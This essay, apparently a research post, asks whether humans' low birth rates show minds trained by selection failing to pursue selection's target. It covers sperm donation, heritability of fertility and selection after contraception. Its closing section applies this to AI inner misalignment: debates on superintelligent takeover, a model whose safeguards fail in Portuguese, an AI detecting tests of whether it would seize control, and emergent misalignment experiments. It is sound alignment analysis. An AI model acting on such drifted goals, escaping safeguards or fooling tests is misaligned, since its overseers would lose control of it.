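In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that most people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They can see that some couples on ordinary incomes raise very large families, but hardly anyone copies them. Symons thought no mind could work by following a general rule to maximize offspring, just as a chess program could not play if its only instruction were to win.

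A couple might want many descendants and still find eight children too much work. Sperm donation removes most of that work, because other people raise the children. Yet Steven Pinker (2025) notes in *Sage of Sex and Psyche*, his tribute to Symons, that sperm banks "are not plagued by reverse embezzlement", meaning that men do not secretly make extra donations. He finds this unsurprising, since none of our ancestors encountered a sperm bank.

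A man with 100 donor children passes on 100 × ½ = 50 genomes' worth of his genes, while a parent of two passes on one. British guidelines let clinics use one donor for up to ten families, so even a donor who stays within the limit can pass on 20 × ½ = 10 genomes' worth if each family has two children by him.

Britain has nearly nine million men in their twenties and thirties, but few take this opportunity. *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), by Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), reports only about 300 to 400 new British sperm donors a year over the past decade.

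But more men apply than become donors. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) studied applicants to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States, which accepted fewer than 4% of them. If British clinics accept a similar share, 400 donors a year would mean about 10,000 applicants (400 ÷ 0.04). Over twenty years that would be 200,000 men, or roughly 2% of those nine million. Others might donate if someone asked them. In an Austrian survey, *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?*, 39% of the men said they were willing to donate, though saying so takes much less effort than visiting a clinic every week.

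The low acceptance rate also makes donation less rewarding than it looks, but about 55% of the applicants withdrew before the bank released any of their samples, according to HFEA's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors*. Of the other 45 in every 100, up to 4 became donors, or about 9%. If an accepted donor has 20 children, a man who persisted could expect 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 children on average. Many couples spend decades raising that number. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would not withdraw, and he would try elsewhere if he were rejected.

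In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks pay donors instead of charging them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because banks want a small number of healthy men who will come back regularly, and they might have to pay those men even if many others would donate for free. In Britain, clinics are allowed to cover only a donor's reasonable expenses.

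### What donors want

Men who do donate give mixed reasons. In *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors*, many former donors remembered donating as an easy way to earn money as a student, and all of them also mentioned helping infertile people. In *Online sperm donation*, men who offered their sperm through a website rated possible motives from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for helping others and 4 for passing on their genes, while half the men said payment was not important at all. Donors at sperm banks care more about money than online donors do, according to *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations*.

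Thirup, Skytte and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Danish men whom a sperm bank had turned down, in *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*. Passing on their genes had been a primary motive for nine of them. Some had almost given up hope of having a family. Another did not want to be a parent but liked the idea that a "biological heir" might one day come looking for him. He clearly valued a genetic link apart from raising a child, though a single heir who found him might have been enough. The interviews cannot show how common such wishes are, because most of the 188 men invited did not take part.

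A few men have fathered very large numbers of children. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, to stop donating sperm. He had fathered at least 550 children, though Dutch guidelines allowed him 25, and together they carry the equivalent of about 275 copies of his genome. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, has said that he has more than 100 children through donation, and he has offered to pay for the treatment of women who use his sperm. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, came closest to reverse embezzlement by secretly using his own sperm on patients. DNA tests have since identified more than 90 of his children.

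These men's motives are hard to judge. Meijer's lawyer told the court that his client wanted to help people who could not otherwise conceive, and Durov says he began by helping a friend. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some prolific fathers mainly enjoy beating the competition. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre thinks Cline and the most prolific donors probably count as maximizers, but not Elon Musk, who has many children and could have had far more by donating. Nobody knows how many men like Meijer there are. The Donor Sibling Registry complains in *Industry Issues* that American sperm banks do not know how many children any one donor has.

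### How much a genetic link matters to parents

Most people who want a child would like one who is genetically their own. In 1994, almost 2,400 births resulted from the use of donor sperm at British clinics. Clinics then introduced a technique for injecting a single sperm into an egg, which allowed many infertile men to use their own sperm. By 2006, births from donor sperm had fallen to about 900, a decline that HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) attributes to the new technique. The injection requires in vitro fertilization (IVF), which costs more than insemination and is much harder on the woman. Many couples evidently thought the father's genetic link was worth the added expense and strain.

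For patients aged 43 to 50, each embryo made from their own eggs had about a 5% chance of leading to a birth, compared with more than 30% for embryos from donor eggs. At those rates, a woman would need an average of 20 embryos from her own eggs to have a child, but about three from a donor's. Even so, slightly more than half of the IVF treatments for women aged 45 to 50 in 2020 did not use donor eggs. Donor eggs are expensive and hard for some women to get, so this figure does not reflect preference alone.

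Nearly half of the treatments used donor eggs. A woman who has a baby this way carries and raises a child without passing on any of her own genes, unless the donor is a relative. A woman who cared only about passing on her genes would prefer even a 5% chance of a baby with her own eggs. These women may well have wanted a related child, but they preferred an unrelated child to none.

Adoption is much rarer than IVF. Just under 3,000 children were adopted from care in England in the year to March 2024, while about 21,400 babies were born through IVF across the United Kingdom that year. The comparison exaggerates how much people value genes, because adoptive parents need official approval and many of the children have suffered neglect. People may also want a newborn or want to experience pregnancy.

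Saskia Hendriks and colleagues found in 2017 that nearly all of the infertile people they surveyed preferred genetic parenthood. But in 2016 the philosopher Tina Rulli had listed eight reasons people might want a genetically related child, and the genetic connection itself was only one of them. The others included physical resemblance, similar personalities, a kind of immortality and the experience of pregnancy. Comparing different routes to parenthood helps to separate these reasons.

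| Person | Passes on own genes | Carries the pregnancy | Raises the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm donor | Yes | No | No |
| Woman who donates a spare embryo | Yes | No | No |
| Woman who uses an unrelated donor's egg | No | Yes | Yes |
| Woman whose female partner carries her egg | Yes | No | Yes |
| Woman who carries her female partner's egg | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adoptive parent | No | No | Yes |

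Resemblance seems to matter to parents even without a genetic link. In an HFEA survey, 82% of patients who had used donor eggs, sperm or embryos said it was important for the donor's ethnicity to match their own. One couple spent two years looking for a black donor. A child from a matching donor may look more like the family and face fewer questions from strangers, even though the child does not inherit the infertile parent's genes.

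Pregnancy also matters in its own right. Some female couples create an embryo from one woman's egg and have the other woman carry it, so both have a physical part in having the child. Pregnancy can matter legally too, because in Britain the woman who gives birth is the child's legal mother even if the egg came from a donor, whereas an adoptive mother needs a court order. Custom also influences people's choices. British Asian patients use donated eggs and sperm less often than white patients, and the HFEA suggests cultural and religious reasons.

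Spare embryos provide a simpler test, because couples who donate them could have more genetic children without going through pregnancy or raising the children. Yet couples seem to donate them rarely. In HFEA's figures, as few as 2% of children born from donor embryos came from an embryo that a couple had donated, and the rest came from separately donated eggs and sperm. Many couples may dislike the thought of strangers raising a full sibling of their own children, which is a natural worry for a parent, but someone who wanted only to spread their genes would welcome it.

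### A child without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares further separate valuing children from valuing genes by imagining a medical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The treatment prevents every illness and greatly extends healthy life, without changing the person's character or causing harmful side effects. They expect many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and almost everyone would be once it was cheap and reliable. They conclude that people like having children and families, rather than propagating DNA.

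In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares had imagined a harsher offer in which someone kills you now and uses your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A pure fitness maximizer should consider this close to the best possible offer, but most people would find it abhorrent.

They might refuse simply because they do not want to die. Soares says he would accept death if the machine instead pursued what he would want on full reflection, but he expects such a machine would soon bring him back to life. So his willingness does not show that he would give up his life for good.

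Parents' willingness to die for their children makes a better comparison. Many would give their lives to save two children, who together carry one genome's worth of their genes. Few would die so that a sperm bank could create a thousand more of their children, although those children would carry 500 genomes' worth. Both choices involve dying, so the difference cannot be explained by fear of death, but it can be explained by love for particular children.

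The DNA treatment has a different weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how treated people would have children. If the new machinery stores the same inherited information as the old DNA and passes it on in the usual way, only the material would change, and a daughter could still inherit her grandmother's musical ear. If the machinery is identical in everyone, the family's inherited differences end with the treated generation. Parents might still accept that loss to save a child's life.

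### Whether passing on traits is enough

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection does not favour extra DNA molecules as such. The relevant gene is the Mendelian gene, a unit of heredity, rather than the molecular gene, a stretch of DNA. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance from pea plants in the 1860s without knowing what DNA did. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people may care about passing on some of their traits, and the essay replies that this is exactly what propagating one's genes means.

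This is a good reply to the version of the DNA experiment in which inheritance continues. Parents who accept a new material in place of DNA but still want children who take after them have not rejected what selection favoured. The essay goes further and argues that most people are already somewhat aligned with propagating their genes, because they want a future with many people similar to themselves in body and behaviour.

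That wish is much less specific than selection's target. Almost any couple's children will walk, talk and fall in love, so a person who wants such people to exist can be content with other people's descendants. One of Thirup's interviewees came closer to the target because he cared about a particular variant. He had red hair and felt a duty to keep "the redhead genes" from dying out. But another redhead's children would have served his purpose equally well.

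People can also pass on traits without genes. A violinist who wants her child to love music can teach an adopted daughter, and may value that more than passing on the shape of her nose.

Sperm donation also tests this wish. If people wanted to pass on as many of their inherited traits as possible, donating would appeal to them as much as if they wanted to copy their DNA. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of TekhneMakre's copies. Those copies would share every inherited trait, so indifference to DNA cannot explain the revulsion. A person can want a child with their own smile and still stop at one child and hope that other families survive.

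### What an imagined choice can show

Yudkowsky and Soares predict how people would answer but do not report a survey. Real answers might differ, especially once people had to trust the doctors. People are also bad at predicting how they will feel about parenthood, as the changes in British parents' plans suggest. Still, an imagined choice can separate things that nearly always go together in real life, and people's answers can show which they care about now.

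Parents might accept the treatment even if they valued DNA a little, because they valued their child's health much more. It would be better to ask whether they would pay to avoid a treatment that changed only the material and left the child's health, appearance and inheritance the same. If they were sure nothing else would change and still would not pay a dollar, the molecule itself would matter very little to them.

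Some parents have already made a small version of this choice. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births after mitochondrial donation, which replaces the mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's healthy ones. The mothers gave up their own versions of 37 genes to protect their children from severe disease. They could have used a donor's whole egg, which would have replaced all of their genes, but they chose a more complicated procedure that kept nearly all of them. This shows that they wanted a genetically related child, but not whether they valued the genes themselves or the family likeness they hoped to see.

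## Allowing for natural selection after contraception

A woman who has a child passes on her genes, including any that made her want one, whether she values the genes or only the child. If differences in how much people want children are partly genetic, descendants of people who want several children should become more common. Birth rates might then recover without anyone changing their mind.

### Why contraception changes what selection favours

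Without contraception, two women with equally active sex lives may each have six children, even if only one of them longs for children. With contraception, the woman who longs for children may have three and the other none. Genes that strengthen the longing would therefore affect the number of births much more where people have reliable contraception. Some of this selection probably began earlier, because withdrawal already gave couples partial control.

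In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), R. A. Fisher looked for inherited differences in fertility. Collins and Page (2018) report in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that he expected a woman to have 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. Mothers pass on half their genes, so doubling 0.21 gives a heritability of about 0.4. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences.

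The grandmothers' figure helps distinguish genetic inheritance from imitation. If daughters simply copied their mothers, the effect of a grandmother's family size should be about 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04. If the resemblance is genetic, it should halve with each generation, to about 0.105, which is close to what Fisher found. But a family can keep its religion or wealth for three generations, so upbringing may explain part of the resemblance.

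Many biologists later assumed that selection must already have removed any genetic differences in fertility. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* attributes this assumption to a misreading of Fisher's fundamental theorem. Collins and Page agree that the heritability of fertility was low before birth rates fell, but they point out that existing genetic differences can have new effects when the environment changes.

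Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and a grandson of the naturalist, applied the idea to contraception in 1960. In a passage that Hardin (1968) quotes in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he suggested that *Homo contracipiens*, people who use contraception to avoid having children, might die out and be replaced by *Homo progenitivus*, people with a strong instinct to have them. He thought this could take hundreds of generations.

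Hardin, an ecologist who wanted society to restrict births, used the forecast to argue against relying on conscience. If people are asked to have smaller families, those who ignore the appeal will leave more descendants than those who respond to it. He added that this holds whether children get the attitude from their parents' genes or their upbringing.

### How fast the average could rise

Animal breeders estimate the speed of such changes with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

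response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus its average in the whole population.

In a hypothetical group of ten women, two have no children, two have one, four have two and two have four. They have 18 children, or 1.8 each. Of the 18 children, 8 come from families with four children, 8 from families with two and 2 from families with one. The average child therefore comes from a family of (8 × 4 + 8 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ 18 = 2.8 children. The selection differential is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0.

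For family size, the differential always equals the variance divided by the average. With an average of 1.8 children, a variance of 1.8 and a heritability of 0.1, the average rises by 0.1 × (1.8 ÷ 1.8) = 0.1 children per generation. Going from 1.8 to 2.1 would take three generations, or about ninety years, if nothing else changed, which is much faster than Darwin expected.

Natural selection may still be too slow to help countries with very low fertility. At the same pace, South Korea would need 13 generations, or nearly 400 years, to rise from 0.8 to 2.1 children per woman. Each generation until then would be smaller than the last, so for every 1,000 babies born at the start, about three would be born at the end.

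### Evidence from twins and genomes

How fast natural selection changes fertility depends on heritability, which researchers often estimate from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, but both kinds usually grow up together. If the correlation in family size is 0.35 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.3.

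Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (*Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, 1999) studied Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 and between 1953 and 1964. Genetic differences accounted for about 30–50% of the variation in fertility among women born in the 1880s or after 1955, but much less among women born earlier or in between. Genetic differences generally mattered less for men.

Genetic influence was strongest where people deliberately controlled their fertility and had fairly equal opportunities. Kohler and colleagues therefore suggest that the genes involved mainly affect how much people want children. Their data on the age at which people first tried for a baby support this. However, identical twins may influence each other more than fraternal twins do. If a woman wants a baby after holding her identical twin's baby, a twin study may count some of that social influence as genetic.

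Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the DNA of unrelated people. In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (2015), Tropf, Stulp and colleagues did this for women in Britain and the Netherlands and found that common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in number of children. The method misses rare variants, so the full genetic share could be higher.

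Other studies search for places in the genome, called loci, that are associated with having more or fewer children. *Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (Barban et al., 2016) used data on the number of children of 343,072 people and the age at first birth of 251,151. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (Mathieson et al., 2023) studied 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 loci linked to number of children or childlessness.

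Many of these loci have more to do with reproductive biology than with the desire for children. They are associated with the timing of puberty and menopause, sex hormones, and endometriosis, a disease that can make conceiving difficult. Variants in one gene are associated with having more children but also with a shorter reproductive life. Genes could still affect the desire for children through thousands of variants, each with an effect too weak for these studies to detect.

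Genes can also affect family size through people's plans. Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, distinguish conscious planning from preferences whose origins people do not notice, such as a pleasure in nurturing. For example, a woman who knows she does well at school may plan to postpone children because she expects a good career. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports that genetic scores that predict more children are also correlated with fewer years of education. Selection might therefore favour traits that make people leave school earlier, even if those traits do not make them fonder of babies.

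We can make a rougher estimate from the resemblance between parents and children, without separating genes from upbringing. In *American Fertility Still Runs in Families*, on his blog Bet On It, Bryan Caplan used American surveys from 1972 to 2022 and found that each extra sibling predicts 0.082 more children. With a selection differential of 1.0, the larger number of children from big families would raise average fertility by about 0.08 children per generation. The table applies the same differential to the other estimates.

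| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Rise per generation | Generations needed to go from 1.8 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish women, born in the 1880s or after 1955 (Kohler and colleagues) | Heritability of 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 1 or less |
| Mothers and daughters (Fisher) | Heritability of 0.4 | 0.4 | Less than 1 |
| Common genetic variants (Tropf and colleagues) | Heritability of 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
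| Americans and their siblings (Bet On It) | 0.082 children per extra sibling | 0.08 | About 4 |

The lower figures seem safer for a forecast. The highest estimates, from Denmark and Britain, come from women alone, and men's fertility seems less heritable. The American figure also fits the Swedish records from Uppsala, in which people from small families had nearly as many children as people from large ones. At 0.082 more children per sibling, someone from a family of four children would have only 0.16 more children than someone from a family of two.

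Even an accurate estimate of heritability may not hold for later generations, as the changes between generations of Danish twins show. Collins and Page note that different genes may affect fertility in different countries, and the same could be true of different periods. If one set of genes leads to large families in 2030 and another in 2060, selection in the first period will do little to raise births in the second.

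### Whether birth rates will recover

Collins and Page added natural selection to the United Nations' population projections. The UN assumed that in countries where fertility has already fallen, it eventually fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, setting heritability at 0.3 and the variance in family size equal to its average. In their model, selection raises average family size by about 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 in a thirty-year generation.

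With these assumptions, global fertility in 2095–2100 is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82. Europe's rate is 2.46 instead of 1.83, and North America's is 2.67 instead of 1.85. The world has 12.4 billion people in 2100 rather than 11.3 billion.

In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object that, once fertility has fallen, the model allows only the previous generation's fertility to influence it. The model implies that birth rates in rich countries should always be rising, but they have mostly fallen over the past half-century. The US rate has dropped by almost one child per generation since 1960. An upward effect of 0.1 children per generation could have gone unnoticed throughout this decline.

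Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of life could delay or prevent a recovery, such as virtual reality so attractive that people spend less time with one another. But they think populations may be adapting to the changes that have lowered births so far. Women in rich countries already have jobs and contraception, so those who still have large families have resisted these influences, and their children may too. A further decline would require a new influence that affects even these people.

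*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) modelled this contest between inheritance and new ways of life. In the model, children inherit a preference for small or large families from their parents, but learn how to live from the people around them. At the start, most people would prefer small families but have large ones because they know nobody who lives differently. Once a few people adopt a way of life with fewer children, it spreads quickly and births fall.

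Whether births recover depends on how often new ways of life appear. If only one appears, people who prefer large families gradually become more common and births recover. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains that low fertility can last indefinitely if new ones keep appearing. A woman whose ancestors resisted the attractions of a career may still prefer some newer way of life to having children.

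Evidence from actual families does not settle which pattern is more likely. Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* finds, in data from 40 developing countries, that the link between parents' and children's fertility breaks down when birth rates start to fall, then strengthens as the decline continues. The stronger link would help selection later on. In France, however, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

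Many people who expect a recovery nevertheless point to selection. Robin Hanson counts Caplan among them in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. An author of the 2018 paper replied there that whether fertility will rise back above replacement is a fair question, and described heritability as one force against the decline. This weaker claim is easier to defend. Selection probably does push births upwards, but the push is small compared with the cultural changes of the past sixty years. Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, also think fertility could stay low.

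### Religious groups and the children who leave them

Upbringing could produce a recovery faster than genes if a group has large families and keeps most of its children. The Amish, a traditional Christian group in North America, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000. At the same rate, they would number 32 million by about 2150. Their growth comes from large families and children joining their parents' church, and requires no genetic difference between them and their neighbours.

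Arenberg and colleagues show that a group with above-replacement fertility can still shrink if too many of its children leave. For example, if women in a group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of the daughters keep their mothers' way of life, 1,000 women have 1,200 daughters but only 960 successors. Unless outsiders join, the group needs to keep more than 83% of its daughters (1 ÷ 1.2) to grow.

Converts do not necessarily solve the problem. In the same example, women outside the group have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom join. The group eventually makes up about three-quarters of the population, which still shrinks by just over 1% per generation. In a survey of this society, daughters of large families would tend to have large families themselves, even though the society was slowly dying out.

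The result depends heavily on the figure of 1.2 daughters. If women had six children, about three of them daughters, half the children could leave the group and it would still grow by 50% per generation. Groups like the Amish could therefore keep growing even if many more of their children left. The example applies better to ordinary religious families, who have only slightly more children than other people.

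Family size can also fall within a high-fertility group. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries, and found that the number of births by age 30 had fallen in all but two. In India it had fallen in all 16 groups defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. The same pattern appears at older ages, so postponed births do not explain the declines.

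Religious Americans have followed a similar path. They have more children than other Americans, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children on average than women born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Selection among families cannot raise average fertility much if the large families are shrinking and their children are leaving religion.

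Neither trend has to continue. A group that lost its less committed members might then keep a larger share of its children, because those who stayed would be the most attached to its way of life. A small group with very large families could therefore still bring about a long-run recovery, but its timing would depend on customs as much as on genes.

### What a recovery would show

Suppose that of 100 women, 60 want and have one child, and 40 want and have three. They average 1.8 children. If all the children grow up to want and have the same number as their mothers, 60 of the 180 will have one child and 120 will have three. The next generation's average will be (60 × 1 + 120 × 3) ÷ 180 = 2.3. The average rises by about half a child, although nobody has changed how many children she wants.

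A recovery of this kind would therefore be little evidence of what people conclude on reflection. Some of the 60 women with one child may have thought hard about why they wanted a family, and their decisions would be no less reflective because other women had more descendants. The modest conclusion of the argument from contraception would also still hold, since those women would have understood what selection favours without adopting it.

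Natural selection after contraception would weaken a different claim, that humanity as a whole has permanently stopped responding to selection. If Charles Galton Darwin was right, people with small families are part of a transition to a population that wants children more strongly, which he called *Homo progenitivus*. Even then, its members need not care about genes, and might refuse to donate sperm or be happy to adopt. Selection would have strengthened their desire for children, which is a proxy for fitness, without making fitness itself their goal.

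Selection would favour anything heritable that led to more births, including earlier puberty, leaving school sooner or forgetting to take the pill, so the wish for children might not become stronger. Selection could also act on reflection. If people who question their desires tend to have fewer children, and this habit is partly heritable, Hardin's argument about conscience would apply to it too. But people who reflected and decided to have four children would pass on their genes as successfully as people who had four without thinking about it.

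The speed of a recovery would help indicate its cause. South Korea's fertility rate rose by 0.05 in one year, while selection with a heritability of 0.1 would take about fifteen years to add as much, so selection cannot have been the main reason. To explain a recovery over several generations, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and then interview their children. If people came to want more children as they grew older, changes of mind could explain the recovery. If each person's wishes stayed the same but more of the next generation came from parents who had wanted large families, selection or upbringing would be the better explanation.

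## Applying the result to AI

Natural selection would need generations to make people want more children, whereas developers can retrain an AI system within days. Some critics conclude from such differences that we can learn nothing about AI from birth rates. Others think people are the best example we have of a powerful selection process producing minds with goals of their own.

### Inner misalignment and three conclusions

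Developers train a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it scores better on some measure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if a trained network pursued goals of its own. They used "inner alignment" for the problem of making those goals match the one that training rewarded. A mismatch is called inner misalignment.

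Suppose developers train a robot to pick up a ball, and every ball in training is red. The robot might learn to reach for red things. In a room with a green ball and a red cup, it would pick up the cup, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

People have used small families to support three different conclusions about trained minds:

- A trained mind need not want what it was selected for.
- Its goals may serve the target badly in new conditions.
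- Reflection will make it discard the target.

Fertility evidence supports the claim about wants, because hardly anyone treats genetic fitness as a goal, including people who understand it. It also supports the claim about new conditions, since couples who use contraception to have small families probably pass on fewer of their genes. It gives little support to the claim about reflection, because people cannot discard a goal they never had, and there is little sign that learning where the wish for children came from makes people want fewer.

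### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies people's evolved liking for sugar with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's eventual desires to be just as hard to predict from its training.

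The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book that year, accepts that evolution illustrates how training for something does not guarantee getting it in unfamiliar conditions, but he thinks it is a poor guide to how difficult the problem is. He argues that evolution had no aim of making beings who would maximize fitness in new environments, while developers will try to do the equivalent with AI. They can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can also shape its mind directly, look inside it to some extent, and train away any desire for power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarized the review in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the book had already answered the points about evolution.

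Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out most of the argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution and examples from AI only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The stronger conclusion also requires that some of the resulting faults be hard to notice or fix, and that some appear only after an AI has deliberated for a long time, corrected itself or built other AIs. MacAskill's list of tools is relevant to finding and fixing faults, but Gillen thinks it doesn't address the ones that appear late. A commenter answered that few readers would understand the book this way.

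Gillen's version is easier to defend, but it also shows that little of the argument depends on birth rates. Birth rates support the premise about prediction, since even Foster, who took the desire to nurture into account, wrongly expected fertility to stop falling. They don't support the premise that some faults appear only on reflection, or the premise about AIs that build other AIs.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, restates the argument without relying on evolution. He says that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives, which happen to balance in a way that produces success during training. He sees signs of such drives in present AI systems, and thinks developers suppress the symptoms without understanding the causes. In his example, a model's safeguards fail when users switch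 to Portuguese. If Bensinger is right, we would have reason to worry about AI even if everyone wanted as many children as they could raise.

In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1–10%, depending on the definition, and called for many different measures to reduce it. He asked how anyone could be so confident that present research, even with help from AI, will not be enough. Both sides therefore accept that trained minds can end up with the wrong goals, but we cannot determine from birth rates whether the resulting risk is 5% or 95%.

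### How training differs from evolution

Natural selection changes genomes, which only guide the growth of brains that then learn for themselves, whereas training directly changes the network that will do the thinking. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably produce adults who want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever environment they grow up in. If so, evolution's failure to produce such people is very weak evidence about training. Developers would face a similar task if they could choose only a network's layout and learning settings, with no say in what it learned, but nobody builds AI that way.

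Quintin Pope made a related objection in 2023. He argued that a forager and a modern office worker are different minds that learned from different experiences, so comparing them does not show how a single trained system behaves when conditions change.

Some people did encounter the new conditions as adults, however. The oldest women in the Matlab study were already about 28 to 39 when the programme's visits began, and the programme still reduced their births. But births fell much more from one generation to the next, so Pope seems right that most of the change came from people who had grown up differently.

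Pope also disputed Soares's forecast of a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI's abilities after which its good behaviour would not last. He attributed the human leap in abilities to culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and before culture nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. If one part in 10,000 now reaches the next generation, culture passes on the equivalent of about 120,000 adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. AI developers do not discard a network's learning in this way, so Pope expected no leap of the same kind. But he thought AIs that helped with AI research could greatly speed up progress.

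Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders choose what to select for. He thinks that if humans had been bred to be friendly and accept correction, they would probably behave that way across the situations they now face. He expects this to fail eventually, but only in minds far more capable than ours. A defender of the evolution comparison objects that the breeding comparison leaves out how people later gained the power to remake their surroundings, which gave them new ways to satisfy old desires. The defender argues that a very capable AI would gain that power too.

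Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, which Hamilton defined only in 1964, so selection could not have favoured those who cared about it under that description. A language model learns about kindness and honesty from human writing before developers train it to act on them, which should make such values easier to instil. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly argues that a model already has the concept of following instructions, so it needs little extra training to apply it widely.

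But our ancestors did have the concept of a grandchild. A dominant wish for as many grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness far more closely than the mixture of comfort, status, curiosity and affection that motivates people. Perhaps selection for that wish was weak because sex and affection already produced children. Even so, the example shows that a mind can understand a goal and care about it somewhat while other desires usually outweigh it.

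MacAskill's point about testing is stronger. An equivalent test in human evolution would have required someone to give foragers contraceptives, observe the effect on births and then change what selection favoured. But the result of a test can depend on where it takes place. Someone who knew only the result of the contraception trial in Burkina Faso might have predicted that people everywhere would keep having large families, yet South Koreans, who presumably have much the same evolved desires, have very small ones.

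Some conditions are also very hard to test. To learn what an AI would do if it could seize control, developers would have to give it that power or trick it into believing that it could. Giving it the power would be reckless, and a capable AI might detect the trick.

In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the risks of brain-like AI, reviewed the arguments about the sharp left turn. Some people think an AI's abilities will extend to new situations further than its good values do, and others think the opposite. Byrnes traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI and how much it will do on its own. He ended up mostly pessimistic. These different assumptions also help explain the dispute about testing, because developers have an advantage over evolution only while they can still check what their systems do.

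### Experiments on AI models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that a comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005 but is no longer much needed, because researchers can now study how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, the fact that most wars have fewer than a million casualties is a sensible starting point for predicting the next war, but it would be absurd to rely on it for a war already under way, when there is direct evidence about that war.

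A model might carry over its ability to follow instructions to new settings, but not its readiness to refuse harmful ones. This could explain two findings that can seem contradictory. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also do so in other languages and in programming. Bensinger's model, however, lost its safeguards when users switched to Portuguese. A model that still followed instructions but lost its safeguards would be more dangerous than one that lost both.

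Some experiments measure how far the effects of training spread. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the model's internal activity before that training to measure how similar each prompt is to the bad training data. In all twelve settings tested, models were less likely to misbehave on prompts that differed more from that data. Models without the bad training showed almost no such pattern, with correlations of −0.07 and −0.10 on two measures, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

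This result is reassuring about bad behaviour that developers instil by accident. The experiment does not show that good behaviour fades in the same way, which would be worrying because a model would then be least reliable in the situations least like its training. Developers usually train good behaviour on much more varied material than insecure code, so fewer situations may be very different from that training.

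*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examines how stable models' learned preferences are. The researchers trained models in two or three stages and classified their preferences after each stage as Republican, Democratic or neutral. They then compared models that started with different preferences but ended with similar ones. To test stability, they intervened in several ways and measured how often a model's answers flipped from one group's majority view to the other's.

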